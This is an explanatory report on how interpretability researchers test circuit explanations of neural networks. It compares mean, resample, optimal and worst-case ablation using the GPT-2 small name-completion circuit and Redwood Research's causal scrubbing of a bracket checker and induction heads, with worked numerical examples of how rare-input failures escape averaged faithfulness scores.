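# Worst-case bounds versus resampling and mean ablation for the unexplained parts of a neural network

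## What an explanation leaves out, and four ways to fill it in

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by working out which pieces of the network do what. Their explanations almost never cover the whole network. An explanation describes what some pieces do on a particular task and leaves out the rest. To test it, a researcher keeps the described pieces running, replaces the rest with something else, and checks whether the network still behaves the same way on the task.

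The result depends on what replaces the unexplained part. Using an average value, a value from another input, or the most harmful value available gives three different tests, and passing each one supports a different claim. The claims differ most for rare inputs, those so improbable under the test distribution that ordinary sampling seldom or never draws them.

### Components, circuits and the remainder

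Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel that every head and MLP block reads from and adds its result to. Because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one. The models in their study have between 234 and 1,188 components of this size, or hundreds of thousands if one counts the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead.

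A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input. A circuit is the subset of components that, according to an explanation, performs a task, and the remainder is everything else. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full network's behaviour when researchers replace the remainder's activations. Some researchers measure faithfulness by counting right answers, while others use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

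Removing the remainder still means choosing a value for it. Later components add up their inputs, so leaving out an activation is the same as setting it to zero, which is a value like any other. Replacing an activation with a chosen value is called ablation. The term also covers tests that switch off part of a network's weights.

### Four replacement values

Let x be an input and r(x) the list of the remainder's activations on x, which is very long for several hundred components. Write s(x, a) for the network's performance on x when the circuit runs as usual and the remainder takes the value a. The score s can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or any other measure where higher is better. The unaltered network scores s(x, r(x)). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the first three ablations below in equivalent notation. The fourth comes from *Compact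 Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which calls it pessimal ablation.

| Ablation | What the remainder outputs | Performance on input x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | s(x, 0) |
| Mean | r̄, the average of r(x′) over a dataset | s(x, r̄) |
| Resample | r(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | average over x′ of s(x, r(x′)) |
| Worst-case | the most damaging value in an allowed set A | minimum over a in A of s(x, a) |

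Zero ablation is the easiest to implement but the hardest to defend, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and it can push the network into states that never arose in training. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to ordinary operation, but both delete only the information that varies across the dataset, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every test sentence follows the same template, the average activation still carries the template, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Unlike averaging, resampling keeps the natural spread of the remainder's values, which is the main reason Redwood Research prefers it in *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations.

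Miller and colleagues found that small changes in method greatly affected the faithfulness scores of published circuits, and that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure throughout. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. These findings are compatible because Li and Subramani removed the circuit and measured the drop in performance, whereas Miller and colleagues mostly asked whether a circuit could perform the task with the rest of the network ablated, which is more delicate to measure. The 0.97 is also a correlation between averages, each over 200 test prompts, which would rarely include an input that occurs once in 10,000.

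Li and Janson explain the replacement value's influence by distinguishing two ways an ablation can do harm. It deletes the information the component carried about x, and it may also insert false information, so that later components treat x as some other input or as nothing they met in training. They call the second effect spoofing. To isolate the first, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average, and call this optimal ablation. They tested it on single components of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the performance loss from the best constant was only 33.0% of the loss from the mean, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zero. By their account, most of the damage in the usual tests therefore comes from spoofing.

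Worst-case ablation is the opposite extreme from optimal ablation. It uses the most effective spoof in the allowed set, so it is a poor measure of a component's importance, but it is useful for bounding how much harm the unexplained remainder could do.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

"Worst case" can refer to the inputs or to the remainder's values, and a test has to settle both.

| | Typical value for the remainder | Worst allowed value for the remainder |
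|---|---|---|
| Average over inputs | average over x and x′ of s(x, r(x′)) | average over x of the minimum over a in A of s(x, a) |
| Worst input | minimum over x of the average over x′ of s(x, r(x′)) | minimum over x and over a in A of s(x, a) |

The usual circuit evaluation belongs in the top left cell. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by writing every such score as an average over two declared distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the choice of interventions. In one of his set-ups, each part of the explanation's state receives a value from another input with probability p. A high score at p = 0.1 means the explanation is faithful under mild disturbance, and the same score at p = 0.5 is a much stronger result. Asiaee also gives confidence intervals for these scores and calls a score certified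 when its interval clears a threshold. Certification in this sense is a statistical claim about an average, whereas elsewhere in this field, and in the rest of this report, a certified bound is a limit proved to hold for every case in a stated set.

The proofs by Gross and colleagues belong in the top right cell. They take the worst case over the remainder and the average over inputs, so they guarantee a minimum accuracy. The network can still fail on some inputs, even though the bound is called "worst-case".

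Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a separate property for each choice. An input-robust circuit must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output on every input in a continuous region, while the rest of the network stays fixed at one value. A patching-robust circuit must stay within δ on a fixed list of inputs, for every value the rest of the network takes as a second input varies over a region. A circuit can have either property without the other, though a single verification run can check for both.

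### When a worst-case result carries over to the real network

Nobody deploys the ablated network, so a test result needs some route back to the real one. For worst-case ablation the route is one line long. If the allowed set A contains r(x), the value that the remainder really takes on x, then

minimum over a in A of s(x, a) ≤ s(x, r(x)).

The left-hand side is the minimum of a set of scores that includes the right-hand side, so the right-hand side cannot be lower. Averaging both sides over inputs gives a lower bound on the real network's average performance, whether or not the explanation is correct. If the explanation is bad, much of the network's performance depends on the remainder, so the minimum is low and the bound is weak but still true.

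Mean ablation does not bound the true score s(x, r(x)). The average r̄ is a single value, quite possibly one the remainder never takes, and s(x, r̄) may be higher or lower than the true score. If the remainder harms or rescues the circuit on only a few inputs, averaging hides that effect. Resampling has the same problem, because a random draw r(x′) is the right value for x′, not for x. If every r(x′) lies in A, the worst-case score is at most the resampling score and at most the true score, but neither of those two bounds the other.

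A must therefore contain r(x) for every input that the claim covers, including inputs nobody has run. A set built from activations observed on a sample, however large, does not meet this condition unless a further argument shows that no other input gives a value outside it. Making A enormous meets the condition but usually makes the bound too loose to be useful. Redwood Research consider the claim that a component's activations are "literally unused", which one could test by substituting huge numbers, and remark that this would wreck the behaviour of real networks. A bound from so large a set would be vacuous, like the statement that accuracy is at least 0%.

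A tighter candidate is the set of values that the remainder takes as the input ranges over a region, which Hadad and colleagues call the reachable activation space. This set contains r(x) for every x in the region, and it keeps the remainder's components consistent with one another because they all come from the same input. But its shape can be very complicated, so proofs often need a simpler set that encloses it. Enlarging A cannot raise the minimum, so the inequality still holds. Gross and colleagues enlarge the set by matching each real input with artificial "relaxed" inputs, at least one of which scores no better than the original. They then prove that if a few boundary cases all score at least b, every relaxed input does too, so a computer only has to check those cases.

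When a test scores a circuit by its distance from the full network, the inequality above becomes trivial, because that distance is zero at the remainder's true value. An upper limit on the distance is more useful. If a proof shows that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output throughout a region, then anything known about the circuit's output there also holds for the network's, to within δ. This is true even if the remainder is replaced with a fixed value, because the proof compares the circuit with the real network at every input in the region. An average distance measured on a sample doesn't provide this guarantee for inputs outside the sample.

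### Searching for bad values and proving there are none

Finding the exact minimum of s(x, a) over A is usually infeasible because thousands of numbers can vary. There are two substitutes, one of which can overestimate the minimum and the other underestimate it.

A search tries replacement values and keeps the worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) samples many pairs of an input and a resampled replacement, and reports the largest KL divergence and the high percentiles instead of the mean. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into small parts and estimates which of them matter on a given input. It searches with an optimiser that adjusts the replacement values to do as much damage as possible. When the decompositions were trained with random replacements alone, the optimiser could find values that made the reconstruction of the model's output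 worse than random.

A search gives only an upper bound on the minimum, because a better search might find a lower value. Finding a damaging value a in A shows that the explanation does not guarantee good behaviour for every value in A, but the remainder of the real network may never take the value a on that input.

A proof gives a lower bound on the minimum, which rules out every failure worse than that bound. Verification programs compute the bound by enclosing sets of values in simpler sets, so it may be lower than the true minimum, and a failed attempt to certify something is not evidence of a real failure.

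In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use both methods to study stand-in networks, which researchers fit to a language model's layers because the stand-ins have features a person can label. They ask how far a stand-in can depart from the original computation when synonyms replace words in a given sentence. Attacks give a lower limit on the largest gap, and a verifier gives an upper limit. On GPT-2, both limits rise in the later layers. A loose verifier could explain a rise in the upper limit, but not in the lower one.

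Their proofs also show how hard it is to satisfy the condition on A. The verifier cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so at each layer the two researchers build a set that encloses activations that altered sentences produce there, and prove the bound for that set. The guarantee extends to all the synonym substitutions only if the set contains every activation those substitutions can cause, and no one has proved yet that it does.

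### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 equally likely inputs, and its answer is right when its margin is positive. The circuit contributes a margin of 2 on every input. The remainder adds +0.5 or −0.5 on 9,999 of them and −5 on the last. So s(x, a) is 1 if 2 + a is positive and 0 otherwise, where a is the remainder's contribution. The real network has a margin of 2.5 or 1.5 on 9,999 inputs and −3 on the last, where it fails, so its accuracy is 99.99%.

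Mean ablation gives 100%. If the positive and negative halves are about equal, the remainder averages roughly −0.0005, so every input has a margin very close to 2 and the failure does not show up. More data would not reveal it, because the average already covers all 10,000 inputs.

Resampling gives 99.99%, which is exactly the right average, but it spreads one input's certain failure evenly over the whole dataset. Each input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the −5, so the bad input passes in 99.99% of draws and each good input fails in 0.01% of them.

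Resampling gets the average failure rate right here only because the circuit's margin is the same on every input. If the circuit instead contributes 6 on the 9,999 ordinary inputs and still 2 on the bad one, the real network is still wrong once in 10,000. But a resampled run now fails only if it starts from the bad input and also draws the bad value. That happens once in 100 million runs, so the resampled failure rate is too low by a factor of 10,000. If the circuit contributes 6 on the bad input and 2 on all the others, the real network makes no mistakes, but the resampled failure rate is still about 0.01%.

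These figures assume that one runs every combination, but in practice one runs a sample. With the simplest confidence interval in Asiaee's paper, estimating an average to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. Estimating it to within a hundredth of a point, the precision needed to tell 99.99% from 100%, takes about 184 million. His better intervals needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments, but they are still intervals around the resampling average.

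For worst-case ablation, suppose A contains every value that the remainder takes, namely −5, −0.5 and +0.5. On each input the worst of these is −5, which makes the margin −3 and the certified accuracy 0%, a valid but useless bound. If A were built from a sample of a thousand random runs instead, the sample would miss the bad input about 90% of the time. A would then contain only ±0.5, and the calculation would give a certified accuracy of 100%, which is false because A omits −5.

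Treating the bad input separately fixes this. For the other 9,999 inputs, the allowed set shrinks to ±0.5, the worst margin is 1.5, and the network is provably right on all of them. The last input counts as a failure. The certified accuracy is now 99.99%, equal to the true accuracy, and the certificate also shows which input the network gets wrong.

This remedy is harder to apply than the small example suggests, because one must know which input is the exception and prove that the remainder stays within ±0.5 on all the others. With 10,000 inputs, one can check this by running them all, but that also gives the accuracy directly, so no ablation is needed. The method is useful only when an argument about the network's structure covers a large group of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues divide the inputs into such groups and prove a separate bound for each. Their results therefore hold for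 any weighting of the valid inputs, including one that puts all the weight on a group that random testing would almost never reach.

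## Mean ablation: the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tried to explain one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output, which at the time was the most detailed attempt of its kind on a real language model.

### The task and the circuit

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100 and places and objects drawn from short lists of common words. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3%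 of the time.

Their explanation is that the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head is included only at the token positions where it performs its function, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

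Two of the 26 heads make the right answer less likely. Eight more are backups, which do little copying until the name movers fail. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over the copying.

### Choosing the average

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that information. They instead averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no completion is correct.

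They also computed a separate average for each template and each token position. The fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, and an average across both would mix parts of speech. Every filler word is a single token, so positions match across sentences from the same template. The original averages used few examples, around seven sentences per template according to Miller and colleagues.

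All MLP blocks ran normally during the test. The explanation doesn't cover them, but the task depends on them. Knocking out every MLP block after the first layer lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The circuit's score therefore reflects 26 heads plus all the MLP blocks, and the test did not ablate a large part of what the explanation leaves out.

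### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average when only the circuit C runs and the other heads are fixed at their means. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

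A simpler circuit did better. It left out the backup heads and the two opposing heads, and its gap was only 0.1. Faithfulness therefore cannot show that a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, and Wang and colleagues added a completeness test for that purpose. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

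For a complete circuit, this gap is small for every K. There are too many sets to try them all, so they sampled. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found sets with gaps up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This search looks for the worst case over which heads to remove, but it still averages over sentences and fills in averages for the removed heads. The simpler circuit did clearly worse on the random sets and whole groups, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search.

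Minimality is the reverse check, which tests whether every head in the circuit contributes. A head passes if there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gives a different score from removing K alone. For example, four heads steer attention away from the repeated name. With three of them removed, the circuit still scored 1.01, and removing the fourth lowered the score to 0.24. Every head had some effect, but for the weakest backup heads it was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

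### What averaging deletes

Mean ablation deletes the variation in a component's output, even when that variation comes from only a few inputs. Suppose a component outputs a large value v on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, so its average output is pv. If p is one in 10,000, replacing the output with its average changes it very little on most inputs but removes almost all of it on the rare inputs where the component is active.

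If the ablation lowers the logit difference by 5 on each rare input, the average score falls by only 0.0005. The gap that counted as 87% faithful was about 900 times larger. With seven sentences per template, the averages themselves come from 105 sentences, and the chance that even one of these is a one-in-10,000 case is about 1%. A component like this looks dispensable, so a researcher building a circuit will leave it in the remainder.

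The backup heads are a real example of something similar, though they become active when other heads are damaged rather than when a sentence is unusual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well they can be found by ablating heads one at a time and ranking them by the effect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.753 with mean ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.603 with zeros. The paper's own ranking, which conditions on the ablation of other heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whichever replacement it used. Finding a component that is usually inactive requires putting the network in a state where the component acts, which a better replacement value does not do.

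Replacing a component's output with its average can also disrupt later layers, because the component may never produce that average itself. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half its inputs and −1 on the rest, so its average is 0. Suppose also that a later unit outputs a − 0.5 when its input a exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The unit normally outputs 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average, but it always outputs 0 when it receives the component's average. A name mover's average output is likewise a blend of many names. Wang and colleagues wanted the blend to represent "some name or other", but the later layers were never trained to treat it that way. Redwood Research includes this among its objections to averaging.

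Researchers still use mean ablation, some of them knowing its limits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside its circuits with dataset averages and reports what share of the model's average performance survives. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls mean ablation strictly weaker than requiring an irrelevant component to tolerate any value it took during pretraining, and says that in early trials the stronger requirement was much harder to meet. (Strictly speaking neither implies the other, since a network could cope with +1 and −1 and still mishandle 0.)

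The same paper also gives an argument for using averages. The usual alternative swaps in activations from a paired prompt, which will miss any part of the network that matters for the task but behaves the same on both prompts. Substituting an average over the whole dataset will disturb that part.

### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues reran the name-completion test with small changes in method. With the original choices, the circuit recovers 87%. When they ablated whole heads, resampling from the three-name sentences gave systematically lower scores than averaging. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered scores. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores. With the circuit's own token positions, the median for this method was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit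 scored the right name further above the other name than the full model does. They found this worrying because that version matches the original hypothesis most closely. Some other combinations scored below 0%. Scores rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

The circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 288%, because the second sentence counts as 500%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. When Miller and colleagues scored sentences one by one, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of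 percent.

In another of their cases, a model has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, while resample-ablating it gave 0%. The resampled activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they inserted false information that pointed to a specific wrong answer, which is a clear case of spoofing.

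Conclusions about mechanisms can also depend on the ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model sees five tokens and a target, ten unrelated tokens, and the same five tokens again, and must then produce the target. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits using resample ablation. Circuits from different bands had somewhat different connections. To test whether these differences mattered, they added the connections specific to one band to the core shared by all five conditions, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others.

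| Model | Own-band advantage, resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage is small but statistically significant in all five models under resampling. It nearly vanishes under zero ablation and is not significant in any model under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a by-product of resampling and that the bands share one mechanism.

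The table supports the first part of that only weakly. In the three larger models, the advantage is bigger under mean ablation than under resampling, though it is no longer significant. Zero ablation cuts circuit accuracy in those models to below half a percent, which is too low for any advantage to show. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia-160M, where the gain under zero ablation is 12.7 points both on the band's own inputs and on the others. The team's follow-up on a grammar task explicitly includes a similar caution. An advantage was again significant under one ablation and not under another, but when the team compared the ablations directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests.

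The raw accuracies differ far more. In Pythia-410M, the shared core alone gets 51% of answers right under resampling and at most 0.5% under mean ablation. Mean ablation is the harsher test here, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found on name completion. This is probably because the resampled prompts differ from the originals only in the five repeated tokens at the end, so the remainder keeps its true activations at every earlier position, including the target's. Mean ablation replaces those activations with averages too. Which ablation is stricter depends on how much information about the original input the substitute activations still carry.

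### The most favourable constant

One response to scores varying this much with the replacement is to choose the replacement by a principle. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component. For this, the replacement must carry no information about the current input x, and they call any method that meets this condition a total ablation. Zeros, dataset averages and activations from an independently drawn input all qualify. The name-completion averages do not quite qualify, because the template of x determines which average is used.

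Let L(x, a) be the distance between the full model's output on x and its output when the component has the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(x, a).

No total ablation has a lower expected loss than using a* as the replacement. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of x, its expected loss is an average of the losses for the values it might draw. That average cannot be lower than the lowest loss any single value achieves, which is the loss at a*. Since none of these methods supplies information about x, Li and Janson argue that any loss above the optimum must come from spoofing.

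a* has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For a circuit, they fit constants for all the excluded components together. On name completion, with circuits of 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the full model 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. The hand-built circuit also compared much better with the circuits found by automated search. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the hand-built circuit already had most of the right parts and that side effects of ablation had worsened its results in earlier tests.

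That is plausible, and for measuring a component's importance the method makes sense. As a test of an explanation, though, it is as lenient as a constant replacement can be. In terms of the performance score s(x, a), where higher is better, and an allowed set A that contains the mean r̄,

average over x of the minimum over a in A of s(x, a) ≤ average over x of s(x, r̄) ≤ maximum over a of the average over x of s(x, a).

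Worst-case ablation is on the left and optimal ablation on the right. They search in opposite directions, and worst-case ablation also picks a new value for every input, while optimal ablation picks one value for all of them. An input that occurs once in 10,000 barely affects that choice, so a good score under optimal ablation shows only that some constant works on average. A bad score shows that the circuit needs information from the remainder, because no constant can make up for what the circuit lacks.

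*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. On name completion, large gaps in agreement between the circuit and the model remained even with jointly fitted optimal constants. Adding 63 omitted head-and-position pairs to the circuit helped much more, raising agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Since GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only 0.7% of the original sentences, a circuit can miss nearly all of these errors and still have an excellent average.

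### What the 87% supports

The faithfulness score also depends on which sentences are tested. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to look for inputs on which the model would fail. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time. Repeating John's name instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Understanding the mechanism helped predict a failure that the faithfulness score did not reveal. Later researchers searched for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's.

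Even within the original templates, the score puts no useful limit on the circuit's error on rare inputs. It compares two averages, so sentences where the circuit overshoots cancel those where it falls short. If the absolute gap had instead been averaged over sentences and had also come to 0.46, a group making up one sentence in 10,000 could still be off by as much as 4,600 in logit difference without raising the average above 0.46. A claim about every input requires a proof that covers them all, which other researchers have produced for mean-patched circuits in small image classifiers.

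The 87% supports a claim about the average logit difference over sentences drawn from these 15 templates. When the output of every head outside the circuit is fixed at its average for that template and position over the three-name sentences, and all the MLP blocks run normally, the mean logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

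## Causal scrubbing: a bracket checker and induction heads

The name-completion test checks which heads the task needs, but not whether Wang and colleagues correctly described what each head does. Every head in the circuit runs as usual during the test, so wrong descriptions wouldn't change the score. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, tests the descriptions too. It resamples activations both inside and outside the circuit, wherever the change should make no difference if the description is right.

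### Matching an explanation to a network

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), an early draft of the Redwood write-up, defines a hypothesis as a triple h = (G, I, c). G is the network drawn as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries one node's output to another. The graph includes the loss, the penalty for a poor answer, so its last node outputs a single number. I, the interpretation, is a smaller graph whose nodes compute features a person can name, such as "the first number is greater than 3". The map c pairs each node of I with a different node of G, and every arrow in I must have a counterpart in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner is irrelevant to the behaviour.

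Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless. A matched swap gives a paired node its activation from another input with the same value of the feature. If a node represents "the first number is greater than 3", its activation on an input that starts with 8 should work as well as its activation on one that starts with 5. A free swap gives an irrelevant node its activation from any input in the dataset.

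The map c does not specify how an activation encodes its feature, so the test checks a weaker claim than the explanation. It checks whether inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable at that node.

Researchers can also rewrite G before the test, provided the new graph computes the same function on every input. For example, they can split a component's output into the value a simple formula predicts and the formula's error. They can then treat the error as irrelevant and replace it with the error from any other input, which tests whether the formula captures everything that matters.

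### One scrubbed pass

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its label is the right answer for this pass.
2. Starting at the output node, look at each node that feeds into it. If the node is relevant, draw a new input that agrees with the current one on that node's feature.
3. Make one unrestricted draw for all the irrelevant nodes that feed into the same place, and use their activations on that input.
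4. Repeat at each relevant node, with its newly drawn input as the current one, until the recursion reaches the network's raw inputs.
5. Compute forwards from these mixed inputs and record the loss.

Redwood's small example is a network that takes three numbers and answers true or false. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D combines their outputs into the answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether either is. C is irrelevant, and so are the second and third numbers as inputs to A, and the first and third as inputs to B. A pass might go like this:

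| Where the draw applies | What it must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | nothing | (5, 6, 7), label "true" |
| D | "either is greater than 3" is true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | "first is greater than 3" is true, as for (8, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 2) |
| B | "second is greater than 3" is false, as for (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 8) |
| C | nothing | (1, 2, 9) |
| Irrelevant numbers going into A | nothing | (9, 4, 1) |
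| Irrelevant numbers going into B | nothing | (7, 5, 2) |

A takes its first number from its own draw and the other two from the free draw, so it runs on (6, 4, 1). B runs on (7, 3, 2) in the same way, and C on (1, 2, 9). If the hypothesis is right, A's output amounts to "yes", B's to "no" and D's to "true", which matches the label. Only the label comes from the reference input.

The first two numbers in the reference were both above 3, but in the scrubbed pass only A's number was. If the network is more confident when both are above 3, this pass has a higher loss than the original. Other passes make the opposite exchange, so the differences can cancel out in the average.

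Each path through the interpretation gets its own copy of the input, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size. Redwood Research prove in an appendix that the input drawn for any single node has the same distribution as the dataset, because choosing a random input and then a random member of its matching group is equivalent to choosing a random input. Scrubbing therefore changes only which activations occur together, and it makes them as independent as the hypothesis permits.

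The score is the share of loss recovered:

share = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when its outputs are paired with randomly chosen inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one that captures no connection between input and output scores 0%. The share can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

### Why resample

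Saying that a component doesn't matter could mean that it can be deleted, which zero ablation tests. Redwood Research instead use resampling to test whether the component's activations carry any information relevant to the behaviour. A component may carry none and still be necessary, for example because later layers depend on it to add a roughly constant amount. Deleting it would then break the network even though the hypothesis that it carries no relevant information is true. Resampling preserves the constant amount and breaks only the link between the activations and the current input.

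Redwood Research makes three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that zero and the mean may both be values the component never produces.

The resulting error can also go in either direction. Suppose a network's predictions of some quantity happen to rise when an irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the predictions were already too high, but improves the score on data where they were too low.

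The last objection is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Redwood Research gives the example of a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is switched off, a backup, M3, takes over. Setting M2 to zero triggers the backup, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling leaves M2 active with the wrong information, so performance falls, which correctly shows that the network uses M2. Redwood calls this example somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small's backup heads behaved much like M3 when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

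Li and Janson object that resampling an activation inserts false information, which they call spoofing. This is a good reason not to use resampling to measure a component's importance, but it matters less in causal scrubbing. If the hypothesis is that later layers ignore the information, then replacing it with false information should do no harm, and any harm is evidence against the hypothesis.

### The bracket checker

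Redwood Research first applied the method to a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two heads each. According to Redwood, it computes the nesting depth from right to left, adding to the depth at each closing bracket and subtracting at each opening one. In a balanced string, the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

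They tested three claims about how the heads do this. Claim 1 is that only three heads matter directly to the output. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the depth never goes negative. Claim 2 adds that the two counting heads get their information from the first bracket and from a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening brackets. Claim 3 adds that the depth-checking head relies on a separate check at every position.

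| Test | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Same 26% chance of "balanced" for every string | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Scores fall as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 different strings in one pass. Redwood Research concludes that the explanation is subtly wrong in several ways, because it either omits some paths or misidentifies some features.

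The second-to-last row of the table shows how generous the scale is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that gave every string that probability without reading it would recover 87% of the loss, more than two of the four scores for the explanation. One of the team acknowledged in a comment that the write-up should have included this comparison, but argued that the scrubbed network stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that a simple recalibration would probably lift it well above the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since even the full hypothesis gets 82% of strings right, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, was less forgiving, and replied that nobody outside the team should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

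### Induction heads

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match best. An induction head uses this to continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", the head finds the token that followed "urs" last time and raises the probability of "ley".

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of how induction heads work in a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. In that account, the query and the value come straight from the tokens. The key comes from a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the position after it, so the induction head can detect that "ley" followed "urs".

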